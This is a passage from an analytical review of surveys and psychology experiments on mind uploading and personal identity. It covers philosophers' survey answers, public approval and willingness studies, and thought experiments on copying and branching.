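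A correlation of 0.36 is moderate. Suppose that out of 100 philosophers, 40 think some future AI systems will be conscious, 30 think an uploaded person survives, and 20 think both. The correlation is then about 0.36. Of the 60 who don't believe in conscious AI, one in six think an uploaded person survives. The share is three times as high among the 40 who do, but that is still only half of them.

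Now suppose that 36 of the 100 accept the teletransporter, 30 accept uploading, and 25 accept both, which gives a correlation of about 0.65. Then 25 of the 36 who accept the teletransporter also accept uploading, compared with only 5 of the other 64. These are not the survey's own proportions, because the real answers had five grades instead of two, but they give a fair idea of how much better answers about the teletransporter predict answers about uploading.

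The teletransporter involves no computer, and the person who steps out has an ordinary living brain. A philosopher's opinion about whether a copy made of new matter would be the same person therefore predicts her answer about uploading much better than her opinion about conscious machines does. Some of the difference may be due to the form of the questions, since the teletransporter and uploading questions both ask the reader to choose between survival and death in a science-fiction case. Bourget and Chalmers tested whether answers depended on seeing the teletransporter question before or after the general question about personal identity, and found no significant effect.

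Philosophers' general theories of personal identity predict their answers on uploading no better than their beliefs about conscious AI do. One reason may be that the label "psychological view" is too broad. As Goldwater argued, someone can think that memory and character make a person who she is and still think she needs the brain that stores them. Another reason may be that accepting uploading requires a belief about minds as well as one about identity, so neither can predict acceptance very well alone.

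*What philosophers believe 2020 edition*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2021), reports that belief in survival by uploading and by teletransporter, in conscious AI and in a Chinese Room that understands is also correlated with belief in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. It is hard to see how this could follow from a theory of the mind. Perhaps some philosophers are more willing than others to accept theories with bizarre consequences. If so, part of even the moderate correlation with conscious AI may have little to do with anyone reasoning from one belief to the other.

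Specialists in the philosophy of mind were a little more favourable to uploading. Among those who took a side, 39.2 per cent chose survival, against 31.9 per cent of other philosophers, so most of the people who know the arguments about machine consciousness best still answered "death". Specialists in cognitive science were about twice as likely as others to say that the Chinese Room understands (40.2 against 18.9 per cent), but any correlation between working in that field and the uploading answer was too weak for Bourget and Chalmers to list. Decision theorists were slightly more inclined to accept survival (a correlation of 0.15), while specialists in medieval and Renaissance philosophy (−0.16) and in the philosophy of religion (−0.13) were slightly less so.

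Philosophers of religion were also more likely than others to say they would choose immortality, with a correlation of 0.26. Presumably many of them hope to get it in some other way. Their answers suggest that wanting to live forever is not a reliable sign that someone would accept uploading. The survey had no question about whether respondents would upload themselves, so it doesn't capture the position of a philosopher like Gäb, who would take the chance without knowing whether he would survive.

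### Who filled in the survey

Philosophers who reply to a survey may differ from those who ignore it, which Bourget and Chalmers call respondent bias. They found that the share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about one and a half times as large among respondents as among the people invited, and that women and historians of philosophy were under-represented.

The uploading question also suffers from "enthusiast bias". Only about 300 people received it as a compulsory question, and the other respondents had volunteered to continue past their first 50 questions. These volunteers were somewhat more likely to be men and to work in the analytic tradition, which produced most of the thought experiments about copying.

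To remove enthusiast bias, Bourget and Chalmers looked only at people who had received a question at random. They also reweighted the answers to match the profession's mix of specialities and genders. The percentages below are lower than the earlier ones because the total includes people who skipped the question or did not know the subject well enough. Everyone received the teletransporter and identity questions, so those answers only needed reweighting.

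| Answer | All who received the question | Received it at random | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading: survival | 25.0% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| Uploading: death | 49.4% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Functionalism | 29.2% | 30.9% | 28.9% |
| Some future AI is conscious | 36.8% | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| Immortality: yes | 43.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% |
| Immortality: no | 39.9% | 44.1% | 45.9% |
| Teletransporter: survival | 31.1% | n/a | 30.1% |
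| Teletransporter: death | 35.4% | n/a | 33.7% |
| Psychological view | 39.5% | n/a | 39.5% |

In the random sample, the uploading figures hardly change, but more philosophers would refuse immortality than choose it, the reverse of the result in the first table. People willing to answer up to a hundred philosophical questions were apparently keener than their colleagues to live for ever, so the first table's figure of 44.9 per cent for choosing immortality is probably too high.

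The reweighted figures also allow a fairer comparison between uploading and the teletransporter, because both now estimate the opinion of the same population. The share answering "survival" is only five points lower for uploading, which is about the size of the sampling error in a group of 300. The share answering "death" is 18 points higher, which is far too large a difference to be chance. Many more philosophers avoided a verdict on the teletransporter than on uploading, so the main effect of involving a computer seems to be that people who might otherwise have hesitated say the patient dies. They may doubt that a computer could be conscious, or they may find it easier to identify with a body than with a program, but the survey doesn't show which.

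The corrections cannot adjust for reasons for ignoring the survey that are unrelated to speciality or gender, such as finding questions about teletransporters silly. About 80 per cent of the respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, and Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge a strong bias towards that tradition and towards English. The correlation between answers on uploading and conscious AI is especially exposed to enthusiast bias because it depends almost entirely on volunteers. Both questions were on the optional list, and very few people can have received both at random.

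### The teletransporter in 2009 and 2020

The first PhilPapers Survey, whose results Bourget and Chalmers (2013) published in *What do philosophers believe?*, had 30 questions, including one on the teletransporter but none on uploading. Of 931 philosophers, 337 chose survival and 290 chose death, a result the physicist Sean Carroll quoted at the time in *Who Are You?* (2009). The question described the case only as "Teletransporter (new matter)".

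In the 2020 survey, more respondents favoured death than survival, by 40.1 to 35.2 per cent, but Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing this with the first survey's result to conclude that philosophers changed their minds. The second survey reached a much broader group of departments and made it easier to endorse several answers. Its main percentages also left out people who skipped a question, whereas the first survey's included them.

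They made two fairer comparisons. One used similar sets of leading departments in both years. The other followed philosophers from the original target group who answered both times.

| | Survival, 2009 | Survival, 2020 | Death, 2009 | Death, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments | 36.2% | 36.0% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| Same people | 39.5% | 35.9% | 32.9% | 33.8% |

In the comparable departments, survival was still slightly ahead in 2020, so most of the apparent reversal came from asking different people and counting their answers differently. PhilPapers also calculates a "swing", which is how much one answer gained relative to the average of all answers to the question. The swing towards death was 1.7 points in the comparable departments and 2.2 points among the same people.

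Among the philosophers who answered twice, the share choosing "survival" fell by 3.6 points, while the share choosing "death" rose by 0.9 points and "other" rose from 27.6 to 30.3 per cent. Moves in opposite directions cancel out in these net figures, so more people may have changed their minds than the totals suggest. After eleven years, the group was more evenly divided between survival and death, and slightly less likely to choose either.

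## What the public approves and would choose

In the PhilPapers Survey, about twice as many philosophers called uploading "death" as called it "survival". Most people outside philosophy have never had to choose between theories of personal identity. In studies of moral approval, psychologists at the University of Helsinki asked nearly 2,000 of them an easier question, whether a scientist in a story did anything wrong by uploading himself. A smaller study at the University of Nottingham measured willingness by asking people whether they would upload themselves if their bodies were dying.

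### The scientist in the story

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported four studies with 952 participants in all. Everyone read a story, based on a passage by Hans Moravec, about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's work to a computer. When the machines finish, they shut down, his body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated nine or ten statements, such as that the scientist had acted irresponsibly or that what he did should be illegal. The researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

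The first participants were 268 Americans who answered online. The next two groups, of 160 and 221 people, were visitors to a large public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, who read the story on a laptop in a temporary laboratory. The last group was 303 people whom the researchers reached through Finnish student associations.

In the first library study, the researchers varied whether the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android body, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. They had thought readers might be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee, which are more like us, but approval did not differ detectably between the four versions. They concluded that people object to the transfer itself and don't care where the mind goes. The evidence for this is thin. Only about 40 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it had no version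 without a transfer, so it could not show that the transfer was what people objected to.

In the second library study, the scientist swallowed a capsule, in case the needle had put people off. All participants read that his brain activity stopped. Some read that his heart stopped too, and others that it kept beating. The researchers also told only some of them how he felt inside the computer. Neither detail affected approval. But a reader who thinks that people die when their brains do would have considered his body dead either way.

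### Purity, disgust and science fiction

Two traits predicted people's judgements in all four studies. People who valued purity approved less, and people who were keen on science fiction approved more. The purity scale comes from a standard questionnaire about moral values and includes items such as whether chastity is an important virtue. For the science-fiction scale, people reported how much of it they consume and how interesting they find it. In the last two studies, sexual disgust also predicted disapproval. The researchers measured it with questions such as how disgusted people would be to hear two strangers having sex.

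The table shows regression coefficients. A coefficient of −0.25 means that someone who scores one point higher on the trait's seven-point scale approves of the scientist a quarter of a point less, if the other traits in the calculation are equal. The American study measured disapproval, so its signs are reversed here to match the others.

| | Americans online | Library visitors, first study | Library visitors, second study | Finnish students |
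|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Science fiction | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Sexual disgust | n/a | n/a | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Religiosity | −0.11 | −0.01 | n/a | n/a |
| Variation in approval explained | 20% | 31% | 32% | 9% |

These effects are modest between people with neighbouring scores but larger between people further apart. In the second library study, two people who were alike in the other traits would differ in approval by about 1.7 points if they were at opposite ends of the science-fiction scale, and by about 1.6 if they were at opposite ends of the purity scale. Few pairs of people are that far apart, and even the best combination of traits explained only a third of the variation in approval.

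Science fiction might make uploading seem normal, or people who already like the idea might seek out stories about it. The studies measured familiarity with science fiction and approval of uploading at the same time, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Finnish men and women differed in how much they approved of uploading, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for familiarity with science fiction.

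The link with sexual disgust is harder to explain. People who worried about germs were no more likely than others to condemn the scientist, even though he had filled his bloodstream with foreign machines. On average, participants rated what he did below 3 out of 7 for disgust. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who are easily disgusted by sex may object to treating a person's mind as an object. Political conservatism does not seem to fully explain the link, since the group's next paper still found it after holding conservatism constant. Laakasuo told the journalist Eric Dolan that his team had found the result repeatedly and still could not explain it (*The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, 2021).

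None of the studies included a comparison story, such as one in which the scientist tests an ordinary drug on himself. People who put a high value on purity might condemn that too, so we can't tell how much of the disapproval is about uploading and how much is about tampering with the human body in general. Laakasuo and colleagues recommend future research on this question.

Religious Americans disapproved of the scientist more than other Americans did, even after the analysis accounted for views on purity. In the first Finnish study, religious people also disapproved more, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for respect for purity and authority. The researchers note that the United States is among the most religious Western countries and Finland among the least.

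The researchers also asked whether approval came from careful thinking, because some visible advocates of uploading belong to LessWrong, an online community devoted to improving human reasoning. Americans who enjoyed analytical thinking disapproved less, by about 0.19 for each point on the scale, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for purity. The people who approved may have been less inclined to see a violation, rather than better at following an argument.

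### Fear of death and attitudes to suicide

In the second library study, people who feared death more also approved of the scientist more, with a coefficient of 0.15. Laakasuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people see uploading as a way to extend life. The result is fragile, because the coefficient fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included sexual disgust. The other three studies did not measure fear of death, but the group's later work cites the link as an established finding.

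The result about suicide is worse, because the paper contradicts itself. According to its abstract, people who condemn suicide are more accepting of uploading. But all four statements on the suicide scale are favourable to suicide (one is that people should have the right to take their own lives), and according to the scale's description, a higher score means more approval. If so, the positive coefficient of 0.15 means that people who approve more of suicide are also more accepting of uploading. Either the description or the abstract's conclusion must be wrong.

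This matters because the researchers use the result to argue that people do not regard the scientist's upload as a suicide. If people who tolerate suicide also tend to tolerate uploading, some of them may regard the upload as a suicide. Others may think that adults can do as they like with their own lives, including ending them or moving them to a computer. The coefficient dropped to 0.07 when the researchers added the moral questionnaire, and could then have been due to chance, so neither interpretation is safe to rely on.

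### Manipulative people

Some AI safety researchers worry that the first people to upload themselves will be callous and might use their new powers against everyone else. This worry prompted *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), in which Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues gave the story to 1,007 English-speaking adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

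The participants completed scales for psychopathy and for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends. A typical statement on the second scale is "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". They also judged 12 dilemmas in which someone could kill or injure one person to save others, for example by pushing a bystander off a footbridge in front of a runaway trolley. The researchers counted people who found such acts acceptable as more utilitarian.

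Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered a prediction that psychopathic people would approve of uploading even after accounting for their utilitarian views. Instead, they found that Machiavellian people approved, partly because they were more utilitarian and partly for some other reason. Psychopathy had no direct link with approval, and Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology* describes it as connected only through Machiavellianism.

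Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that antisocial people might take up uploading in disproportionate numbers, but they measured only whether people approved of uploading, not whether they would do it. A manipulative person may see nothing wrong with what the scientist did because he is rarely bothered by things that shock other people, yet he might still be horrified at the thought of letting machines dismantle his own brain. To test their conclusion properly, researchers would have to ask manipulative people whether they would upload themselves, and preferably what they would do afterwards.

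### Belief in an afterlife

The same 1,007 people had also answered questions about the afterlife and the meaning of their lives. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) compared those answers with their approval of the scientist. The analysis was exploratory and used data the researchers already had, so the 2021 and 2023 papers don't provide two independent samples.

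| Belief about the afterlife | People | Average approval (1 to 7) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 | 4.41 to 4.74 |
| Unsure | 369 | 4.21 | 4.07 to 4.36 |
| There is one | 340 | 3.91 | 3.75 to 4.06 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people who denied an afterlife leaned slightly towards approval, and believers were close to neutral. The two groups' averages differ by 0.67 points, but judging by the confidence intervals, individual scores within each group typically varied by about 1.5 points either side of the average. The groups' views therefore overlap considerably. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disbeliever would approve more than a randomly chosen believer about 63 per cent of the time.

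Laakasuo and colleagues think people who expect to live on after death may disapprove of uploading because they see it as suicide, or as an attempt to make a decision that belongs to God. These believers also seem to have less need for uploading, but the researchers point out that not needing something is no reason to condemn it, just as people with good eyesight don't disapprove of glasses. The suicide explanation conflicts with the group's own conclusion in 2018 that people don't see uploading as suicide, although it would fit the 2018 data if the suicide scale really was scored as described.

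The wording of the afterlife question shows that moral approval is only loosely connected with beliefs about survival. To deny an afterlife, participants had to agree that a person's conscious personality "ceases permanently when the body dies". Taken literally, this means that the scientist in the story doesn't survive the procedure, since it leaves his body lifeless on the ground. Yet the participants who chose this answer approved of him the most. Presumably they were thinking of ordinary deaths, but some may have believed that the scientist was dead and seen nothing immoral in what he did.

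People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved less of mind uploading. The correlation was −0.19, so this feeling accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in approval. Feeling that one's life makes sense and feeling that it has a purpose had no separate effect once the researchers took mattering into account. The link between mattering and lower approval held among believers, disbelievers and the unsure. It appeared strongest among the unsure, but the three groups' confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may not be real.

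Laakasuo and colleagues offer two explanations for the link with mattering. People who expect to leave something lasting behind may feel they already have a kind of immortality. Or they may regard the human body as sacred and uploading as a violation of it. The survey contained no questions that could distinguish between the two.

### Why approval says little about computationalism

None of the three Helsinki papers reports a measure of computationalism. The researchers asked participants about their morals, personalities, fears and taste in fiction, but not whether a computer could have a mind or whether a person is the pattern in her brain. In 2018 they concluded that the intuitive separation of mind from matter is relevant to how people judge uploading, but they had not measured that intuition either.

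Disbelief in an afterlife is a poor measure of computationalism. Someone who thinks only living tissue can feel may be an atheist, and a computationalist may be religious and expect to be resurrected. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether computationalists are the people who accept uploading.

The story would also hide a participant's doubts. In the story, the scientist wakes up inside the computer, so anyone who takes it at face value has to assume that the emulation is accurate, is conscious and is the scientist. The vet, the microscopist, the woman with the twin and the widower could therefore all approve, though none of them would accept the scan.

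The scientist also undergoes gradual replacement, whereas the dying patient's doctor offered scan-and-copy. The researchers chose gradual replacement so that participants would not have to think about two copies of the same person, so the studies did not test how people would judge branching. The published descriptions of the story mention no illness, so participants may have pictured a healthy man experimenting on himself. Sattler and Pietralla found in a 2022 study of brain stimulation and brain implants that people tend to be more comfortable with brain technology that restores a normal ability than with technology that provides a superior one. Participants might therefore judge a dying patient more kindly than they judged the scientist.

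The samples were not typical either. About two-thirds of participants in the 2021 study were atheists or agnostics. They had signed up to take surveys for money, though Laakasuo described them to Dolan as more or less a random sample of native English speakers. The averages in the table are more useful for comparing groups than for estimating what any country thinks.

### Whether people would do it themselves

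Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, studied people's willingness to upload by building a website that tells the stories of two uploaded men through short video clips. Nathan, from the Amazon comedy *Upload*, dies at 27 and lives on as an avatar in a virtual world for people who can afford it. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, has his brain scanned in 2015 and finds himself in an underwater facility in 2104, after an impact from space has devastated the Earth. The 128 participants, most of them recruited through Prolific, spent an average of 71 minutes on the site and answered questions along the way.

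On the website, 38 per cent of respondents said they would upload if their physical body were dying. A sizeable proportion were unsure, and fewer than half refused outright. Of the questions in these studies, this is the closest to the one a dying patient would face, though it didn't specify how long respondents would otherwise live or how likely the procedure was to work.

In an earlier online survey, conducted by Thornton in 2020, just over a quarter of 82 people were willing and almost twice as many were not. Thornton and colleagues conclude that attitudes have become significantly more favourable, but the evidence that willingness has increased is weak. The increase is 11 or 12 percentage points, and the samples are so small that the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points either way, so there may have been no increase. The two groups were also made up of different people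 who had gone through very different procedures. Someone who has just spent an hour watching two likeable emulations may be more willing to become one. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that the clips may have influenced the answers and that they lacked the money for a control group that answered the same questions without watching them.

For comparison, they cite a 2016 Pew Research Center poll of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The poll was about computer chips that would help healthy people concentrate and process information, a much smaller step than uploading. Roughly two-thirds of respondents were worried about such implants and did not want one. That makes it risky to assume that 38 per cent of the general public would accept the destruction of their brains, but the Pew question concerned healthy people, who have much less to gain than someone who is dying.

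### Originals, copies and bodies

Most of the website's visitors wanted to survive only as an original, but 28 per cent would also accept surviving as a copy. Since 38 per cent were willing to upload, at least one participant in ten would upload but would not accept being a copy. They may have thought that an emulation would be the original, or they may not have tried to give consistent answers. The clip that participants had just watched was not a neutral introduction to the question, because in it Simon says that the copies are "not us" and feels that he is a mere copy, left behind while the "original" Simon is launched to safety in space.

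The website borrowed three more questions from the game, in which Simon says that he isn't troubled by no longer being strictly human and that he is a direct continuation of his earlier self. Most participants disagreed with the first statement, and only a minority agreed with the second. The most popular answer was that life as an emulation would be a new chapter. Thornton and colleagues think this comes closest to the view that people can branch, though they call the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The answer fits almost any theory. A widow who moves to another country also begins a new chapter, and nobody concludes that she has branched or been replaced.

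Participants were clearer about what they wanted to be uploaded into. Just over half preferred a physical body, many said it would depend on the kind of body, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was least popular. They were not keen on a robot body either. Thornton (2024) notes in her doctoral thesis on this research, *Our futures in mind uploading*, that avatars were unappealing even though more people now use virtual reality. Some participants disliked the idea of losing touch with the real world. If the dying patient shares these preferences, a doctor who can offer her only a virtual world is offering the option she is least likely to accept.

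### What people hoped for and feared

Participants chose the three most appealing features of uploading from a list of 13 and then the three most worrying from a second list. Their first choice earned three points, their second choice two points, and their third choice one point.

| Most appealing | Points | Most worrying | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
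| Increased happiness and well-being | 98 | Life would lose its meaning | 71 |
| No physical pain | 81 | Hacking or lack of privacy | 66 |
| Continuing to learn and develop | 75 | Being just a copy or clone | 66 |

The wish to stay with loved ones ranked far above everything else. It also dominated the answers when Thornton and colleagues asked an open-ended question about what would make life as an emulation worth living. Some people wanted to do things they had never dared to, and several said they would need a purpose. Enhanced intelligence, which Kurzweil regards as one of the great attractions of uploading, scored only 32 points.

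Given the choice, 41 per cent of respondents preferred a fixed extension whose length they could decide, and over a third preferred immortality. People who chose the extension wanted time to say goodbye or finish what they had started, and several feared that an endless life would be lonely or boring. Some of those who chose immortality did so because they were afraid of death, and one wanted it only with the right to end it.

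Just under a quarter wanted neither. Some thought that people should not try to be God, which is close to the objection that Laakasuo and colleagues attribute to believers in an afterlife. Others accepted death as part of life, and one said, "There is a charm in becoming compost". Arguments about consciousness or identity would not remove these people's reasons for refusing, just as they would not remove the widower's.

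The list of worries suggests the same thing. The fear of being just a copy received 66 of the roughly 700 points that participants awarded, while abuse, hacking and the question of who would own their minds received 225 in total. People can worry about torture without expecting to be the victim, but the fear is most personal for those who believe they would be the one inside the computer. In the earlier calculation, these fears reduce *v*, the value of the uploaded life, but not *p*, the chance of surviving. Laws against tampering with emulations, or a reliable way to switch oneself off, might therefore persuade some of the people who refuse, even if philosophers never agree about survival.

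## Experiments on whether a copied person survives

The Helsinki researchers didn't ask people whether the scientist survived. Other researchers have asked directly whether someone survives a transplant, a loss of memory or a duplication. Several started from two stories the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1970.

In the first story, a machine gives each of two people, A and B, the other's memories and character. An experimenter will then give one body a large sum of money and torture the other. If A selfishly chooses beforehand which body gets the money, he will presumably pick B's, because it will have his memories, so it looks as if A and B have swapped bodies.

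In the second story, a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after wiping out your memories and replacing them with someone else's. You still expect to feel the pain, although he plans to do to you just what the machine did to A. Williams thought this reaction was the stronger of the two and sided with bodily continuity. Other philosophers have taken the conflict between the two reactions as a sign that nobody should trust such stories.

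A doctor could describe a destructive scan in either style. He could tell the patient that her mind will move to a computer, or that a machine will slice up her brain and something else will then remember her life.

### Brain transplants and memory wipes

*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier experiments. Blok, Newman and Rips found in 2005 that when doctors in a story move a person's brain into a new body, people say the person survives if the memories remain intact and does not survive if they are lost.

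Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno repeated this in 2010 with a scale from 0 to 9. The average answer was 5.95 when the memories survived and 4.09 when they didn't. Memory clearly made a difference, but neither average is far from the midpoint of 4.5. An average of 4.09 doesn't show that most people thought the patient had died. If 60 people out of 100 answered 5 and the other 40 averaged 2.7, the average would be almost the same, even though a majority leaned towards survival.

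Nichols and Bruno also tested a version of the torture story. In it, doctors have to wipe your brain to stop an infection, and afterwards they will give you painful injections. Participants tended to say that they would feel the injections, though none of their memories or character would remain. Some explained that their experiences or their "sense of feeling" would continue. Nichols and Bruno got the same pattern when they told both stories about "you" or both about someone else. This counts against Williams's suspicion that people reacted differently because he had told his first story about other people and his second about "you".

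These answers seem to conflict, because survival requires memory in the transplant story but not in the injection story. However, the experiments don't test framing alone, because the experimenters described two different operations, whereas Williams described one procedure in two ways. Someone who says that a person survives a memory wipe but not a botched transplant may think that losing the body matters.

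Latham and colleagues ran a larger experiment. The team included Kristie Miller, one of the two defenders of the attitude-dependent view. They recruited 1,517 Americans online and kept 733 after excluding those who skipped questions or failed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of eight stories, which varied in whether the operation was a transplant or a memory wipe, whether it succeeded, and whether injections followed. In the failed operations, neither the person's psychology nor the person's body continued.

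In all eight versions, a majority said they survived. In the versions without injections, fewer people said so after a failed operation than after a successful one, so some of them did care about memory or the body. In the versions with injections, failure made no detectable difference.

A second experiment, with 1,109 people after similar exclusions, tested possible reasons for this. In one version, participants were told that no stream of consciousness would connect their mental states before the operation with any after it. Another version replaced the doctors with scientists who had no interest in whether anyone survived, in case people were deferring to the doctors. Neither change had a detectable effect. In a third version, the person who existed afterwards had a separate name, to make it easier to think of someone new. This reduced survival answers only after the failed memory wipe,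 and 62.5 per cent of participants still said they were the person with the new name.

Latham and colleagues suggest that people may believe in a "featureless soul", which could continue without any particular memories or body. Alternatively, people may have several concepts of survival, including one so broad that almost any patient who wakes up counts as having survived.

The wording of the questions could also explain the results. People ask "Do you survive the procedure?" about any risky operation, and a patient who wakes up with total amnesia has survived in that sense. Participants could only answer yes or no, so they could not say that they survived in one sense but not in another. Those who read about injections were asked whether they would feel the pain, not whether they would survive, so the higher figures after failed operations with injections could come from the pain or from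 the change of question.

The phrase "same person" has a related ambiguity. *One—But Not the Same* discusses the old example of a general who was once a small boy. We may doubt that he is the "same person" he was in boyhood, meaning that he has changed a great deal, but by calling both the boy and the general "he", we have already treated them as numerically identical. An experimenter who asks whether a patient is still the same person after losing his memory may get an answer about how much the patient has changed.

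### One person on two planets

Philosophers usually assume a person cannot be in two places at once, so branching is a problem for anyone who thinks a copy would be the original person. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Weaver and Turri tested whether ordinary people assume this too.

The experiments use stories about Derek, who owns a teletransporter. In one version of the first experiment, he wants to visit his wife on Venus, and a man steps out of the machine there and hugs her. In the other version, he also wants to visit his mother on Mars, and a man steps out on each planet at the same instant. Derek's house on Earth is then empty. Of the 50 people who read about two arrivals, 70 per cent said that Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother.

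Five more experiments tested possible explanations. In one, surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. In another, the travellers fetch clothes or children, and no relatives greet them as Derek. In later versions, the two Dereks stay apart for up to a week, or one gains weight while the other loses it. The last version was much shorter and gave exact times. The table includes only people who read about two Dereks.

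| Story | People | Said Derek did both things | Put Derek in both places | Agreed it was the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to wife and mother | 50 | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| Half a brain in each body | 51 | 73% | 51% | 69% |
| Fetching clothes or children | 101 | 78% | 81% | n/a |
| Apart for a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| Gaining or losing weight | 100 | 77% | 88% | 78% |
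| Short version with exact times | 48 | 70% | 79% | 88% |

Weaver and Turri conclude that our ordinary judgements of identity do not require a person to be in only one place at a time. The result recurred across their experiments, but the answers were less firm than the percentages suggest. In the first experiment, 70 per cent said that Derek hugged both women, but only 56 per cent answered the next question by saying he was on both planets. At least 14 per cent therefore gave answers that are hard to reconcile. The figures for location are higher in the later experiments, but these asked where Derek had been "at any point in the story", so participants could choose both planets if they thought he had visited one after the other. In a comparison version of the last experiment, where Derek arrived on only one planet, 19 per cent still put him on both, so some participants were probably confused.

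The single-arrival version of the first story is closer to the dying patient's situation, and 86 per cent of Weaver and Turri's participants said that the man hugging Derek's wife was Derek. In the PhilPapers survey, only 35 per cent of philosophers answered "survival" to the teletransporter question. The philosophers may see a difficulty that the participants missed, but the story also makes survival easy to assume. Readers are told that Derek wants to visit his wife, then that a man steps out and she greets him as her husband. Those who know *Star Trek* novels would already expect the traveller to survive.

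### Whose eyes the story uses

In *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, De Freitas and Rips (2024) doubted that people think one person can be two. In their first experiment, 350 people imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them, body and brain, and then said whether "you" was the original, the copy, both or neither. When the original stayed alive and the scientists confirmed that the copy had the same physical and psychological traits, 87 per cent chose the original and the other 13 per cent chose both.

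In another version, the scientists kill the original just before the copy wakes. This case is the most like a destructive scan, except that the copy has a living brain, so doubts about whether computers can be conscious don't arise. Here 11 per cent of participants chose the copy and 13 per cent chose both. About three-quarters therefore did not identify with the copy, even though only the copy was still alive.

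The researchers then varied the story. They asked some people to imagine themselves in the copy's place. Others read that waking up as the copy "feels just like you, but that you somehow switched bodies". A last group read this and also that they could look back at the original body and hardly believe they had just been in it. In every version, the copy was perfect and the scientists in the story killed the original.

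| What participants read about the copy | "The copy" | "Both" | Either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists confirm that it is identical | 11% | 13% | 24% |
| Participants imagine being in its place | 26% | 15% | 41% |
| It feels just like you | 22% | 27% | 49% |
| It also feels that it was just in the original body | 29% | 32% | 61% |

Killing the original had raised the share of people who identified with the copy, alone or together with the original, from 13 to 24 per cent. Telling the story from the copy's point of view raised it to 61 per cent. Each group had 79 to 99 people, so the margin of error on the difference between the first and last rows is about 14 points either way. The people in the first row came from the earlier experiment, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but that experiment had found a similar effect within a single sample.

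This doesn't contradict Nichols and Bruno, who varied only whether the story was about "you" or someone else. In both versions, readers followed the patient from before the operation. De Freitas and Rips instead started the story after the procedure and called whoever woke up "you", which strongly implies that the reader survived. Omoge (2023) explains in *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity* that Nichols distrusts thought experiments that use the word "I" because he thinks imagination responds to that word in a peculiar way. He thinks stories without it may be a better guide to the self.

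De Freitas and Rips next told 176 people the version that favours the copy and then added that the scientists had revived the original. Of the 56 who had identified with the copy alone, 19 kept that answer, 23 switched to both, 13 switched to the original and one chose neither. Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory predicts responses like those of the 13 who switched to the original, since the original now has a better claim than the copy, but it doesn't predict those of the 23 who chose both.

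The same theory would help to explain why so many of Weaver and Turri's readers said that Derek was in two places, while few of De Freitas and Rips's participants chose "both". Most people prefer the original if he is still there, but have no reason to favour either of two equally good successors once he has vanished. De Freitas and Rips confirmed that this difference matters by adapting the Derek story for another 269 people. Of those asked to say who Derek was, 62 per cent answered "both persons".

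The researchers nevertheless argue that people can't really represent themselves as two. They asked other participants in the Derek experiment who could get into bed with Derek's wife that evening, expecting a practical question to make them think harder. Fifty-seven per cent still said both. The researchers report a statistically significant decline, but a five-point gap between two groups of about 130 is weak evidence.

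In their last experiment, 103 people tried to experience two houses at once. Only 26 per cent said that they had felt like two consciousnesses. The rest had imagined one consciousness that flipped between the houses, saw them side by side or saw one laid over the other. Yet participants' average agreement that they would exist in both houses was 78 out of 100. This need not trouble someone who believes that people can branch, because each of the two people would see only one house after branching, while the person imagining both has only one mind to do it with.

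### Whether people think like dualists

Psychologists often explain resistance to copying by intuitive dualism, the tendency to think of the mind as separate from the body, whatever one claims to believe. On this account, people assume that a machine can duplicate only the body, so they think the duplicate would lack whatever makes someone who she is.

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed children of 5 and 6 a live hamster and a machine that appeared to duplicate it. The children thought that the second hamster shared more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. In another study, children thought that the machine was less likely to copy the hamster's memories than recorded events. The researchers conclude that young children seem to regard some mental properties as distinct from physical ones.

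According to Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early*, Hood thinks adults are much the same, and that most of us are convinced the mind is a special entity, distinct from the body. This could explain why some people refuse uploading. A patient who thinks a scan cannot capture her memories expects an inaccurate emulation, as the microscopist does, though for a different reason.

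It doesn't explain why people would reject a copy they accept as accurate. De Freitas and Rips's participants read that the copy had all their psychological traits, and most still didn't identify with it. Some may have privately doubted what they read, but the woman with the identical twin refuses even though she has no such doubt about her emulation.

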